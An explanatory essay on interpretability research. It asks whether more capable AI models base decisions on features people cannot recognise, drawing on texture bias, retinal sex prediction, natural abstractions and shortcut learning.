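# Do more capable AI models decide on features that people cannot recognise?

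## What does it mean for people to recognise a model's reasons?

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple arithmetic units. Engineers choose a training procedure and a set of examples, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are good enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these networks, points out that engineers therefore decide how a model learns but not what it learns. As a result, a network that sorts photographs or medical scans doesn't come with a list of the features it uses to sort them. Someone has to find those features, and people may or may not recognise them.

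Whether people can recognise a model's reasons matters to anyone who must approve or reject what it proposes. A doctor given a model's diagnosis of a skin photograph can wait to see how the patient fares, or can ask whether the model relied on the lesion or on a ruler beside it. Checking the reason can catch a mistake before any harm occurs, but only if the doctor can recognise that reason. If more capable models based their decisions on properties that no doctor uses or can see, this kind of supervision would weaken just as the models became good enough for people to hand them more decisions.

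### Features, and features that decide

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs one of a thousand labels. It learned to do this from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network has several layers between the grid and the label, and each turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers that a photograph produces in these layers are the network's representation of it. A feature is a property of the input that the representation carries, such as striped fur, a round outline, or a faint regularity among the pixels that nobody has a word for.

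Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues use it for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, though they allow that a network may work with concepts that have no natural human description. Their definition rules out unrecognisable features, so asking whether models use such features requires a wider definition that includes those concepts.

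A model can represent a feature without that feature affecting its output. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested AlexNet on 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. People tend to go by shape and answer "knife". AlexNet's label matched the shape for 16.4% of the pictures, the texture for 41.8%, and neither for the rest. Of the pictures where its label matched one or the other, it matched the shape in 28.2%. Yet when Hermann and colleagues examined the later layers of networks trained on ImageNet, they could extract more information about shape than the classifications reflected. Such a network therefore represents shape, but its decision feature, meaning the feature that changes its output, is much more often texture.

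Researchers usually do this sort of extraction with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to predict whether some concept is present in the input. High accuracy shows that the activity carries the information, but not that the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) demonstrate this in *What shapes feature representations?* They trained networks to report one of three properties of artificial images (shape, texture or colour). Training made the two irrelevant properties harder to read from the activity, but probes still identified them more often than chance. They also tested an untrained AlexNet on pictures of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter. Probes on a late layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. The untrained network had not learned to decide anything, so the letters could hardly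 be among its reasons.

Finding information in a system's internal activity does not show that the system uses it, a problem neuroscientists have long known as "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder can identify objects from activity in the eye, but that does not mean the eye recognises objects, as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) partly addresses this problem by defining an internal state as a representation only if the system itself can use the information the state carries. But a system that can use information may not do so. The same problem arises with language models, whose internal activity holds much more information than their next-word predictions contain, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026).

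What would settle the matter is an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and watching whether the later computation changes as expected. One version, which Barez and colleagues describe under the name of amnesic probing, is simple enough to write down. Let *h* be the list of numbers in a layer and *w* the direction along which a probe reads the concept. Researchers replace *h* with

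*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

which deletes whatever part of *h* lies along *w* and leaves the rest alone. If the model's performance then drops, the deleted information mattered, provided that the deletion took nothing else with it. If performance holds steady, less follows than one might hope, because the network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Three senses of "legible"

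Suppose an intervention has shown that a feature drives a model's decision. The feature is legible if a person can recognise it, which can mean three things. It may be *already in use*, meaning that people rely on it when they do the task themselves. It may be *learnable*, meaning that people do not use it but would pick it up if shown it. Or it may be *recoverable*, meaning that present tools can extract it from the model in a form that a person recognises. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and photographs of the retina show how a feature can be legible in one sense but not another.

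Eye doctors study photographs of the retina for signs of disease, but they do not learn to tell a patient's sex from them and had no known way of doing so. Neural networks can do it rather well. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on about 174,000 images, and it reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.93. The AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen male eye as more male than a randomly chosen female one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

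Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to teach doctors this ability. They trained a network on far fewer photographs (3,306), mapped the regions that influenced it, and had it alter photographs to make them more "male" or more "female". They used the results to form 14 hypotheses about how the eyes differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up on another 400. Male eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more nodes, denser vessels in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The team then showed pairs of photographs to 26 ophthalmologists and asked which was the man's. The doctors scored 51.6%, no better than chance, but 65.9% after about 15 minutes of instruction and practice. A group of 31 people with no medical experience of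 such images improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%.

People were not already using these features, but they could learn them. It is harder to say whether people could recover them from the network. People guessed at the features from hints the tools supplied, then tested the guesses statistically. The tests established that male and female eyes differ in five ways, but not that the network relied on these differences. Establishing that would have required altering the differences in the photographs and checking whether the network's output changed. The network probably did rely on some of them, since the tools' hints led people to them.

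The doctors still did much worse than the best network. They picked the male eye from a pair 65.9% of the time, which can be compared directly with a network's AUC, because AUC is the probability of choosing correctly from such a pair. The team's own network did about as well as the doctors, with an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another, but the best network in the comparison by Delavari and colleagues, trained on 1.8 million images, reached 0.97. Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* takes the remaining gap to mean that there are more differences to discover. That may well be right, but some of the gap may come from features that people can name but cannot use precisely. In the final test, male eyes had on average 351 vessel branches and female eyes 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group. A person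 glancing at a photograph cannot count the branches and weigh such a small difference exactly, as a computer can.

Learning the rule does not seem to have been the hard part. Delavari and colleagues cite an older finding about sexing day-old chicks, a skill thought to take years, in which novices matched professionals once someone had pointed out the right feature. But people don't necessarily start using a feature just because they can learn it. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a follow-up in patients with diabetic eye disease, still describes sex as something that ophthalmologists cannot detect above chance. That is a fair description of the profession, though not of the 26 who took the training.

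*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) helps to place these senses with a diagram of human knowledge, H, and machine knowledge, M, as overlapping sets. Features already in use belong to the overlap, M∩H. Learnable features start in M−H, the knowledge only the machine has, and can move into the overlap, as happened when Schut and colleagues taught four chess grandmasters ideas drawn from the program AlphaZero. Recoverability doesn't correspond to a region, because it depends on the tools available for isolating features. A familiar feature may be so tangled in a network's activity that no method isolates it, and a method may cleanly isolate an unfamiliar feature that no one can identify.

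In the diagram, M includes features that a model carries but never acts on, like the shape information that AlexNet mostly leaves unused, because Schut and colleagues use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably. Only the decision features count as a model's reasons. Schut and colleagues also define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and test for one by checking that it transfers to another agent and helps that agent with a task. This test is a sensible way to find things worth teaching, but it cannot measure how much of M−H people would never learn, because it excludes anything that cannot pass from one learner to another.

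### What the tools can and cannot recover

Recovering the features a model uses depends on tools, and each of the common tools can miss some of them. A probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect, so it can confirm that a model represents striped fur but cannot find a feature that nobody has thought to label, which is the kind at issue here. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, since the model may represent it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

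An attribution map (often called a saliency map or heat map) marks the parts of an input that most affected the model's decision. It doesn't show which property of those parts mattered. In the retina study, the maps highlighted the optic disc and the vessels, and people had to guess whether their size, brightness, sharpness or number was important. Barez and colleagues add that different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some maps hardly depend on the model's parameters.

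The sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activity *h* of the model under study from a long list of candidate features *z*, few of them active at once. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where D turns the features back into activity, the left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilding, and the right-hand term penalises the use of many features. Because the method starts from the model's own activity, it can surface features that nobody expected. It cannot show that these are the units in which the model computes. Barez and colleagues report that a fresh run from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of them, and that researchers still have to intervene on a feature to learn whether it affects the output.

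A person must still make sense of the result, and can succeed at one part of this while failing at another. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) distinguish between pointing to where a feature will be active in a new picture and describing the feature in words. They also asked participants how sure they were of their descriptions. Of the six vision models in the study, participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, but agreed least about what those features were. This should concern anyone who approves a model's decisions because they recognise its reasons, since people can feel that they recognise a reason when they don't.

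### What grows when capability grows

Capability is how well a model performs its task. Scale is the size of the model, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. The two usually rise together. Newer models tend to be larger and more accurate, but they also tend to be trained with different methods and on different data. Capability may therefore be only one of several causes of a trend across models.

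The texture experiments can support opposite conclusions about whether better models decide more as people do, depending on which models are compared. Hermann and colleagues found that architectures with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally relied less on texture. Three of their networks, with accuracies of 71.8%, 76.6% and 80.3%, favoured shape in 11.2%, 19.5% and 23.1% of cases. AlexNet was an exception, with the lowest accuracy (56.4%) and the highest preference for shape (28.2%). The researchers also changed how they cropped, blurred and recoloured the training photographs for ResNet-50, the middle network of the three, and trained it for longer. Its preference for shape rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

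The retina studies have a milder version of the same weakness. AUC rose from 0.72 with 1,746 training images to 0.97 with 1.8 million. The extra data may explain most of that rise, but the teams also used different photographs and networks. Colin and colleagues did compare models of matched size, and people still understood some models' features better than others'. The models were trained by different methods, and their performance on other tasks did not explain the gap.

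The answer also depends on whether one counts the unrecognised features or measures their share of the decision. Suppose a weak model bases a decision on ten features, two of which no person recognises, and a strong model bases the same decision on a hundred, ten of which no person recognises. If each model weights its features equally, the strong model has five times as many unrecognised features, but they account for half as much of the decision. The two measures would therefore support opposite conclusions about whether models' reasons are getting stranger.

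The number of unrecognisable features is a less reliable measure than their share, because it depends on how the autoencoder is set up. Colin and colleagues set their sparse autoencoders to produce ten features for each dimension of the layer under study, which gave 3,840 features for the smallest model and 7,680 for each of the others. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several, such as "bank" into "investment bank" and "river bank", even though the model has not changed. The share is more reliable if each feature is weighted by how much the output would change without it, although features interact and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Even when the share is low, an unrecognisable feature can decide an individual case. If the familiar considerations on each side nearly cancel out, a feature with a fiftieth of the weight can tip the decision, and a reviewer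 who recognised everything else would miss it.

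## Why might stronger models come to use features that people do not?

There are theoretical reasons to expect either answer. Training rewards features that predict the right output, whether or not a person would recognise them, which suggests that models will use more unfamiliar features as they improve. But there may be only a few good ways to describe the world, in which case capable models and people should end up with much the same concepts. In the best-known picture of the question in AI safety, models' concepts become more like people's for a while and then less.

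### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) published a graph of how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is. The idea comes from Olah, who studies what individual units in neural networks respond to. Very simple models are easy to interpret, because people can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Interpretability then drops, because weak networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones that only roughly fit. As capacity grows, the concepts become crisp and interpretability rises, until the model performs about as well as a person. Beyond that point the concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien", and interpretability falls again.

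Hubinger reports Olah's general impression that better models have clearer concepts. Hubinger's one example is InceptionV1, a later and more accurate image classifier than AlexNet that was also more interpretable. This supports the graph's climb in interpretability, but the final descent was a conjecture. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that learned by playing against itself, belonged on the graph, Olah offered only "wild speculation". He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped that people could understand them with effort. On this reading, people can learn "alien" features, but doing so takes more effort as models improve. Hubinger suspected that the descent assumes an unaided human overseer, and that interpretability might hold steady or keep rising for an overseer with AI assistance.

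Olah later asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition that might or might not be true. He still saw a pattern in some image models. A network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no layer between input and output, and very hard to understand if it has one. Larger digit and photograph classifiers are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah called these impressions neither rigorous nor systematic. He had not shown the features to a panel of people, as Colin and colleagues later did.

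Olah also listed several possible causes, which have different consequences for legibility. If weak models use confused concepts because they cannot express the true ones, then the features themselves become more familiar as models improve. But the weaker models may have overfitted, learning accidents of their training examples, and a harder dataset would fix that without changing the model's capability. Or the clearer models may have less superposition, the packing of several unrelated features into the same units. The stronger model's features might then be no more familiar than the weaker one's, only easier to recover. The vertical axis of the graph therefore mixes two senses of "legible": how familiar the features are and how easily they can be recovered.

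In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan accepted that image classifiers appear to use nearly human concepts, but thought this weak evidence while nobody knew how the networks construct those concepts. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a given unit, they get bizarre, unrecognisable pictures, which suggests that they do not really know what the unit represents. Even familiar concepts can be hard to extract, as neuroscientists find when they try to recover them from a brain's wiring.

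Neel Nanda, another researcher who studies the insides of networks, rejected the curve for language models. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a post from December 2022, centres on an exchange in which Nanda pointed out that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah saw in images. The post's author replied that this might still fit, because one-layer models could sit on the first peak, with the large models of the day still in the valley. That reply preserves the curve but makes it hard to refute, since any model people find obscure can go in the valley and any they find clear can go on a peak. The author also noted that GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was already superhuman in some respects, so it was unclear where "human-level" should fall on the horizontal axis. One commenter suggested plotting the amount of a model's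 ability that people can explain. A tiny language model is easy to explain partly because it does very little, so the amount explained could grow with capability even as the fraction explained shrank.

### The argument for divergence

The argument that models will move away from people does not need Olah's curve. Its first step concerns what training rewards. As Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues put it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Suppose that the label *y* is +1 or −1 and that a feature *f* assigns each input *x* a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. In their simplest version, training minimises

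−E[ *y* · (*b* + Σ *w*_f *f*(*x*)) ]

where E is the average over the data, *b* is a constant and *w*_f is the weight on each feature. A feature affects this quantity only through E[*y*·*f*(*x*)], its average agreement with the label. Nothing in the formula refers to people.

The second step is that once a model has extracted everything that familiar features offer, any further gain must come from features that people do not use. This requires that such features exist and that the model has enough data to find them. Fainter features take more data to detect. Estimating a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two classes with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200 examples of each class, and a difference half as large takes four times as many for the same relative precision. A larger training set therefore allows a model to detect fainter features, which is one way in which scale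 could lead models to use features that people do not.

A worked example shows how much faint features can add. Let a model sort inputs into two equally likely classes. For each feature, let d′ ("d-prime") be the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. If the feature follows a bell curve of the same width in each class, the best rule puts the boundary halfway between the averages, and its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. When features are independent within each class, their squares add:

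d′² = d′₁² + d′₂² + d′₃² + …

One familiar feature with d′ = 2 gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. A faint feature with d′ = 0.2 gives only 54.0% on its own, where guessing gives 50%. But 100 independent faint features add 100 × 0.04 = 4 to the total squared d′, as much as the familiar feature does. The squared total is then 8, so d′ is 2.83 and accuracy rises to 92.1%. With 400 faint features, the squared total is 4 + 16 = 20 and accuracy is 98.7%.

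| Features the model uses | Total d′ | Accuracy | Share of squared d′ from faint features | Accuracy without the familiar feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar feature | 2.00 | 84.1% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Familiar feature and 100 faint ones | 2.83 | 92.1% | 50% | 84.1% |
| Familiar feature and 400 faint ones | 4.47 | 98.7% | 80% | 97.7% |
| Familiar feature, measured better | 4.47 | 98.7% | 0% | 50.0% |

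The model with 400 faint features would lose only one percentage point of accuracy if it ignored the familiar feature. A reviewer who saw the model rely on that feature would recognise something real that added little to its accuracy.

The last row has the same accuracy without any unfamiliar feature. Suppose the familiar feature has a d′ of only 2 because the weaker model measures it badly. If a stronger model in effect averages five readings with independent errors, the noise shrinks by a factor of √5 and d′ grows from 2 to 4.47. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has found new features or measures an old one more precisely.

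Real tasks probably involve some of each. In the retina study by Delavari and colleagues, male and female eyes differ in the number of vessel branches by a d′ of roughly 0.27. That difference is nearly as faint as the features in the example and would yield about 55% accuracy by itself, yet people can name it. A faint feature need not be unfamiliar, so a model could add hundreds of faint features that a person would recognise by measuring carefully. Better measurement could not raise this d′ very far, because much of the spread presumably comes from real differences between people's eyes. Where the groups being compared really do overlap this much on the familiar features, those features do run out, and the second step of the argument holds.

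The example also depends heavily on the features being independent. If the 400 faint features had a correlation of just 0.01 with one another within each class, their joint contribution to the squared total would fall from 16 to about 3.2, and accuracy would fall from 98.7% to 91.0%. Adding more of them would hardly help, because their joint contribution could never exceed 4. Features of natural images often vary together, so the number of predictive features in a dataset is a poor guide to how much they can add.

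In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a very similar case, in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and the rest are individually almost useless. With 400 of these weak features, each averaging 0.15 in one class and −0.15 in the other, a classifier that ignores the strong feature and averages the weak ones is right 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.3 towards the wrong class can make their average indicate that class. Tsipras and colleagues call such features non-robust because they predict the label on ordinary data, but a small change can make them predict the wrong one. They proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under this attack. Very high accuracy requires relying on the weak features because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, however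 well the model measures it. The theorem doesn't establish whether strong features in real tasks have a similar limit, which has to be tested empirically.

### The argument for convergence

The opposing argument starts from the fact that few of the world's details matter. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of balls bouncing in a box without losing energy. Small uncertainties about their positions and speeds grow until nobody can predict any of them, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone who wants to predict the box's effects on something far away needs only those three quantities. Likewise, billions of things could conceivably affect a sled's speed, from the angle of the hill to the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen is enough to make the speed repeatable.

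The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. Wentworth divides it into three claims: most physical systems have a short summary that contains whatever matters at a distance, people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same ones. If all three claims hold, a stronger model will use much the same concepts as people, because it has the same world to predict. The second claim is essential for people to recognise the model's features, because without it every capable model might learn the same summaries while people used different ones.

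*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns part of this into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it can also be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be worked out from any chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about a distant one.

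If Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of whatever variable Bob uses. Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain any information that appears in both, and Alice's variable consists only of such information. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each of them alone determines hers.

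The theorem is less reassuring about superhuman models than it may seem. It assumes that both agents predict the observables equally well, but a model that surpasses people predicts something better than they do. Natural latents also do not always exist. Even when a translation exists, a person may not be able to carry it out.

It also covers only some of what a model uses. If we split the 400 faint features into two groups of 200, each group alone identifies the class with 92.1% accuracy, and within a class the groups are independent, so the class is approximately a natural latent. A single faint feature is not, because it can hardly be predicted from the other group. Two systems could therefore agree on what a cat is but use quite different cues to spot one. So the two arguments conflict less than they seem to, since convergence is most plausible in what models recognise, and divergence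 in the evidence they use to recognise it.

In the comments on Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, readers raised other objections, many of them about people. One noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today may live in a "pre-0 culture" for concepts that an advanced AI will discover. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by tracking the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge. If people with the same kind of brain can misread each other's concepts so badly, then living in the same world does not guarantee that people and AI models will recognise each other's concepts.

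Wentworth replied that different minds need not use all the same natural abstractions. For example, a tribe near the equator may never need the concept of snow. He claims that these concepts are discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, so once two minds both have one, a few examples are enough to establish which one they mean. He also accepted that some summaries are too large for a human brain to hold, such as the full range of DNA sequences that make something a tree, although people can still refer to them and learn things about them. Under this version of the hypothesis, a strong model could have many concepts that no person uses, but they would be easier to point to, and often easier to learn, than arbitrary patterns.

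The features a system uses also depend on what it can observe. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the hypothetical example of two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Perhaps only the first would form a concept of blue. An image classifier receives exact pixel values and a person does not, so one would expect them to differ in their use of faint features.

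### Why models might come to resemble one another

In a second argument for convergence, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, and a model that learned enough from either would represent the same underlying events. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this convergence.

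- *Generality.* Every additional task rules out some representations. Fewer can serve a hundred tasks than ten, so models that do more have less room to differ.
- *Capacity.* If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Two small models may settle on different approximations, where two large ones would both reach the optimum.
- *Simplicity.* Many internal schemes can fit the same data, but deep networks favour simple ones, and Huh and colleagues suggest that larger networks do so more strongly.

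All three are reasons for models to resemble one another, but they are reasons for models to resemble people only if human representations are also near the point where models converge. The generality argument may even count against a resemblance to people, because a set of tasks that includes some people do badly would rule out the human way of representing things. Simplicity also differs between networks and people. A weighted sum of 400 faint features is about as simple a calculation as a network can perform, but no person could do it by eye. Models could therefore converge on features that no person recognises. Ilyas and colleagues expect separately trained models to learn similar non-robust features, and use this to explain why an image altered to fool one model often fools another.

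Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Systems built for one narrow task may find efficient shortcuts and never converge. Developers often try to imitate human reasoning, so some of the resemblance to people may reflect their choices rather than pressure from reality. The measured agreement between vision and language models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, have since traced much of the reported convergence to measures that favour larger networks, though agreement about which items are near neighbours remained after they corrected for this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that capacity alone is unlikely to explain the agreement, because a representation depends on the test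 data as well as the model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations.

The most direct reason to expect models to learn human concepts is that people produced much of the training data. One commenter on Wentworth's post observed that a model which must predict the English caption under a picture has to understand the picture in English terms. Another noted that a concept with no basis in nature becomes worth learning once enough influential people act on it. Even a model that is otherwise superhuman cannot predict court rulings without some grasp of what judges mean by "justice". This is a strong argument that models will represent human concepts, but a model may represent a feature without basing its decisions on it. Text also contains regularities that its writers never noticed, and training rewards models for using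 those too.

### What each side predicts

The two arguments imply different results when researchers remove the familiar features from an input. If stronger models improve by adding unfamiliar features, the removal should lower their accuracy less as they get stronger. In the worked example, accuracy falls by eight percentage points with 100 faint features and by one point with 400. If stronger models instead improve by measuring familiar features better, the removal should reduce even the best of them to guessing.

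The two kinds of model should also make different mistakes. A model that relies on faint features will sometimes fail on an input that any person finds easy, because those features indicate the wrong answer. A model that measures familiar features more precisely should fail mainly where those features are ambiguous, which is where people fail too.

Wentworth's version of convergence implies that people could learn many of a strong model's unfamiliar concepts from a modest number of examples. The Platonic hypothesis implies that as models improve, they will agree more with one another, but more with people only on tasks that people do well. Olah's curve predicts that models should become easier to interpret until they reach roughly human performance, and harder after that. Human data can pull a model towards human concepts only if the model trains on it, so systems that learn by playing against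 themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did, should be among the first to depart from those concepts.

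## Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

The best-documented cases of models deciding on the wrong features are shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more realistic conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term. For example, Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. This only helps with X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on.

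A larger model could rely on shortcuts either more or less than a smaller one. It can better represent the feature its developers intended, but it can also pick up more of the accidental regularities in its data.

### How training comes to favour a shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a case simple enough for a proof. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label *y* is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the training examples. The remaining numbers are noise. A network that learns XOR labels every example correctly, including the exceptions that a network copying the third number gets wrong.

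Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights in the direction that most reduces the error. Early on, the push towards a feature depends on how well it agrees with the label on average, which is the E[*y*·*f*(*x*)] in the formula from Ilyas and colleagues. For the third number this is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if λ is 0.1. For the first and second numbers it is zero, because neither predicts the label without the other. Training therefore strengthens the shortcut immediately, but it strengthens XOR only in units that already combine the first two numbers in roughly the right way.

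Leaving out logarithmic factors, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that each training step changes the strength of the two features by about

shortcut: η(*w*_shortcut + θ)
XOR: at most η(*w*_XOR + θ/√*d*)

where η is the size of the steps and θ the size of the random starting weights. Both features grow like savings at compound interest, but the top-up to XOR is smaller by a factor of √*d*, which is 100 if the input has 10,000 numbers.

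Later the shortcut also slows the learning of XOR. The network learns most from examples it classifies wrongly or with low confidence, so it learns little more once the shortcut lets it classify nearly all examples correctly and confidently. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, a network with enough data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut will still get almost all ordinary examples right and almost all exceptions wrong. The proof covers a very large range of network widths, so adding units within that range does not help.

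More exceptions do help. In simulations with a less reliable shortcut, some units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network divided into units that used XOR and units that used the shortcut, which it never entirely forgot. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised version with one unit. There the shortcut grows until the network's confidence in it matches its actual reliability, 1 − λ. From then on XOR grows at the rate

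*R* = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

If XOR starts with a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of training time when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. Longer training can therefore overcome a shortcut, but it takes longer when fewer examples contradict the shortcut.

### What happened as models grew

Texture was the best-known shortcut in the image classifiers of the late 2010s, though Hermann and colleagues showed, by retraining a ResNet-50, that reliance on it depended heavily on how the training photographs were prepared. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Enlarging a network well beyond the size it needed to fit its training data could improve its average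 accuracy while making it less accurate on the rare combinations, such as a waterbird on land. Discarding some of the common combinations from the training data avoided this problem.

Those networks learned one task from one dataset. Today's models train on far more varied data, which should contain more exceptions to any given shortcut. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether 15 models that answer questions about images still rely on shortcuts. They started with questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly, and looked for cases where something in the picture had misled it, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day that makes the model answer "rainy". For each case they generated ten new pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case only if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate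 on the pictures with the feature, which left 124 shortcuts.

All 15 models scored below chance (40.7%) on the original 124 questions. That set was built from GPT-4o's errors, which makes it unfair to GPT-4o, so the generated pictures are better for comparing models. The table pairs smaller and larger models from the same developer and shows their accuracy on generated pictures that contain a shortcut and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

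| Smaller → larger model | Pictures with a shortcut | Ordinary questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 → 90 billion parameters | 42.6% → 38.1% | 73.1% → 78.2% | 30.5 → 40.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 → 32 billion parameters | 42.8% → 42.4% | 79.8% → 77.6% | 36.9 → 35.2 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 23.4% → 47.0% | 73.6% → 82.7% | 50.2 → 35.7 |
| Qwen-VL Plus → Qwen-VL Max | 31.7% → 42.9% | 72.7% → 78.8% | 41.1 → 35.9 |
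| o4-mini → o3 | 51.5% → 50.0% | 82.0% → 85.5% | 30.6 → 35.5 |

The gap narrows in three pairs and widens in two. Only the first two pairs have published sizes, and the larger model does no better on the shortcut pictures in either. Accuracy on the shortcut pictures is more clearly related to capability than to size. Across all 15 models, it has a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on ordinary questions. Some of that correlation must reflect a general ability to read pictures. The gap is also an imperfect measure of reliance on shortcuts, since the shortcut pictures are computer-generated and most of the ordinary questions are not.

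Changing the training data improved accuracy far more than any change in the table. Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model further on pictures containing some of the shortcuts, then tested it on different ones. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. However, its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that it had been using shortcuts to get some ordinary questions right.

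Language models also use shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns (sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb). Their motivating example is a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning. To control what models learned, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on about 21,600 statements of fact in which each type of fact always had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts rewritten in another type's pattern.

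The scores of the instruction-trained versions fell from 0.93 to 0.42 at 1 billion parameters, from 0.92 to 0.51 at 7 billion, and from 0.94 to 0.40 at 13 billion. The largest model's score fell the most. It scored much higher than the smallest on paraphrases of the familiar pattern (0.84 against 0.53), but replacing key words with their opposites barely affected any of the three. The training data contained no exceptions, and LaBonte and Muthukumar would expect a shortcut to be hardest to dislodge in that case. Real data are rarely so one-sided, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about ordinary models.

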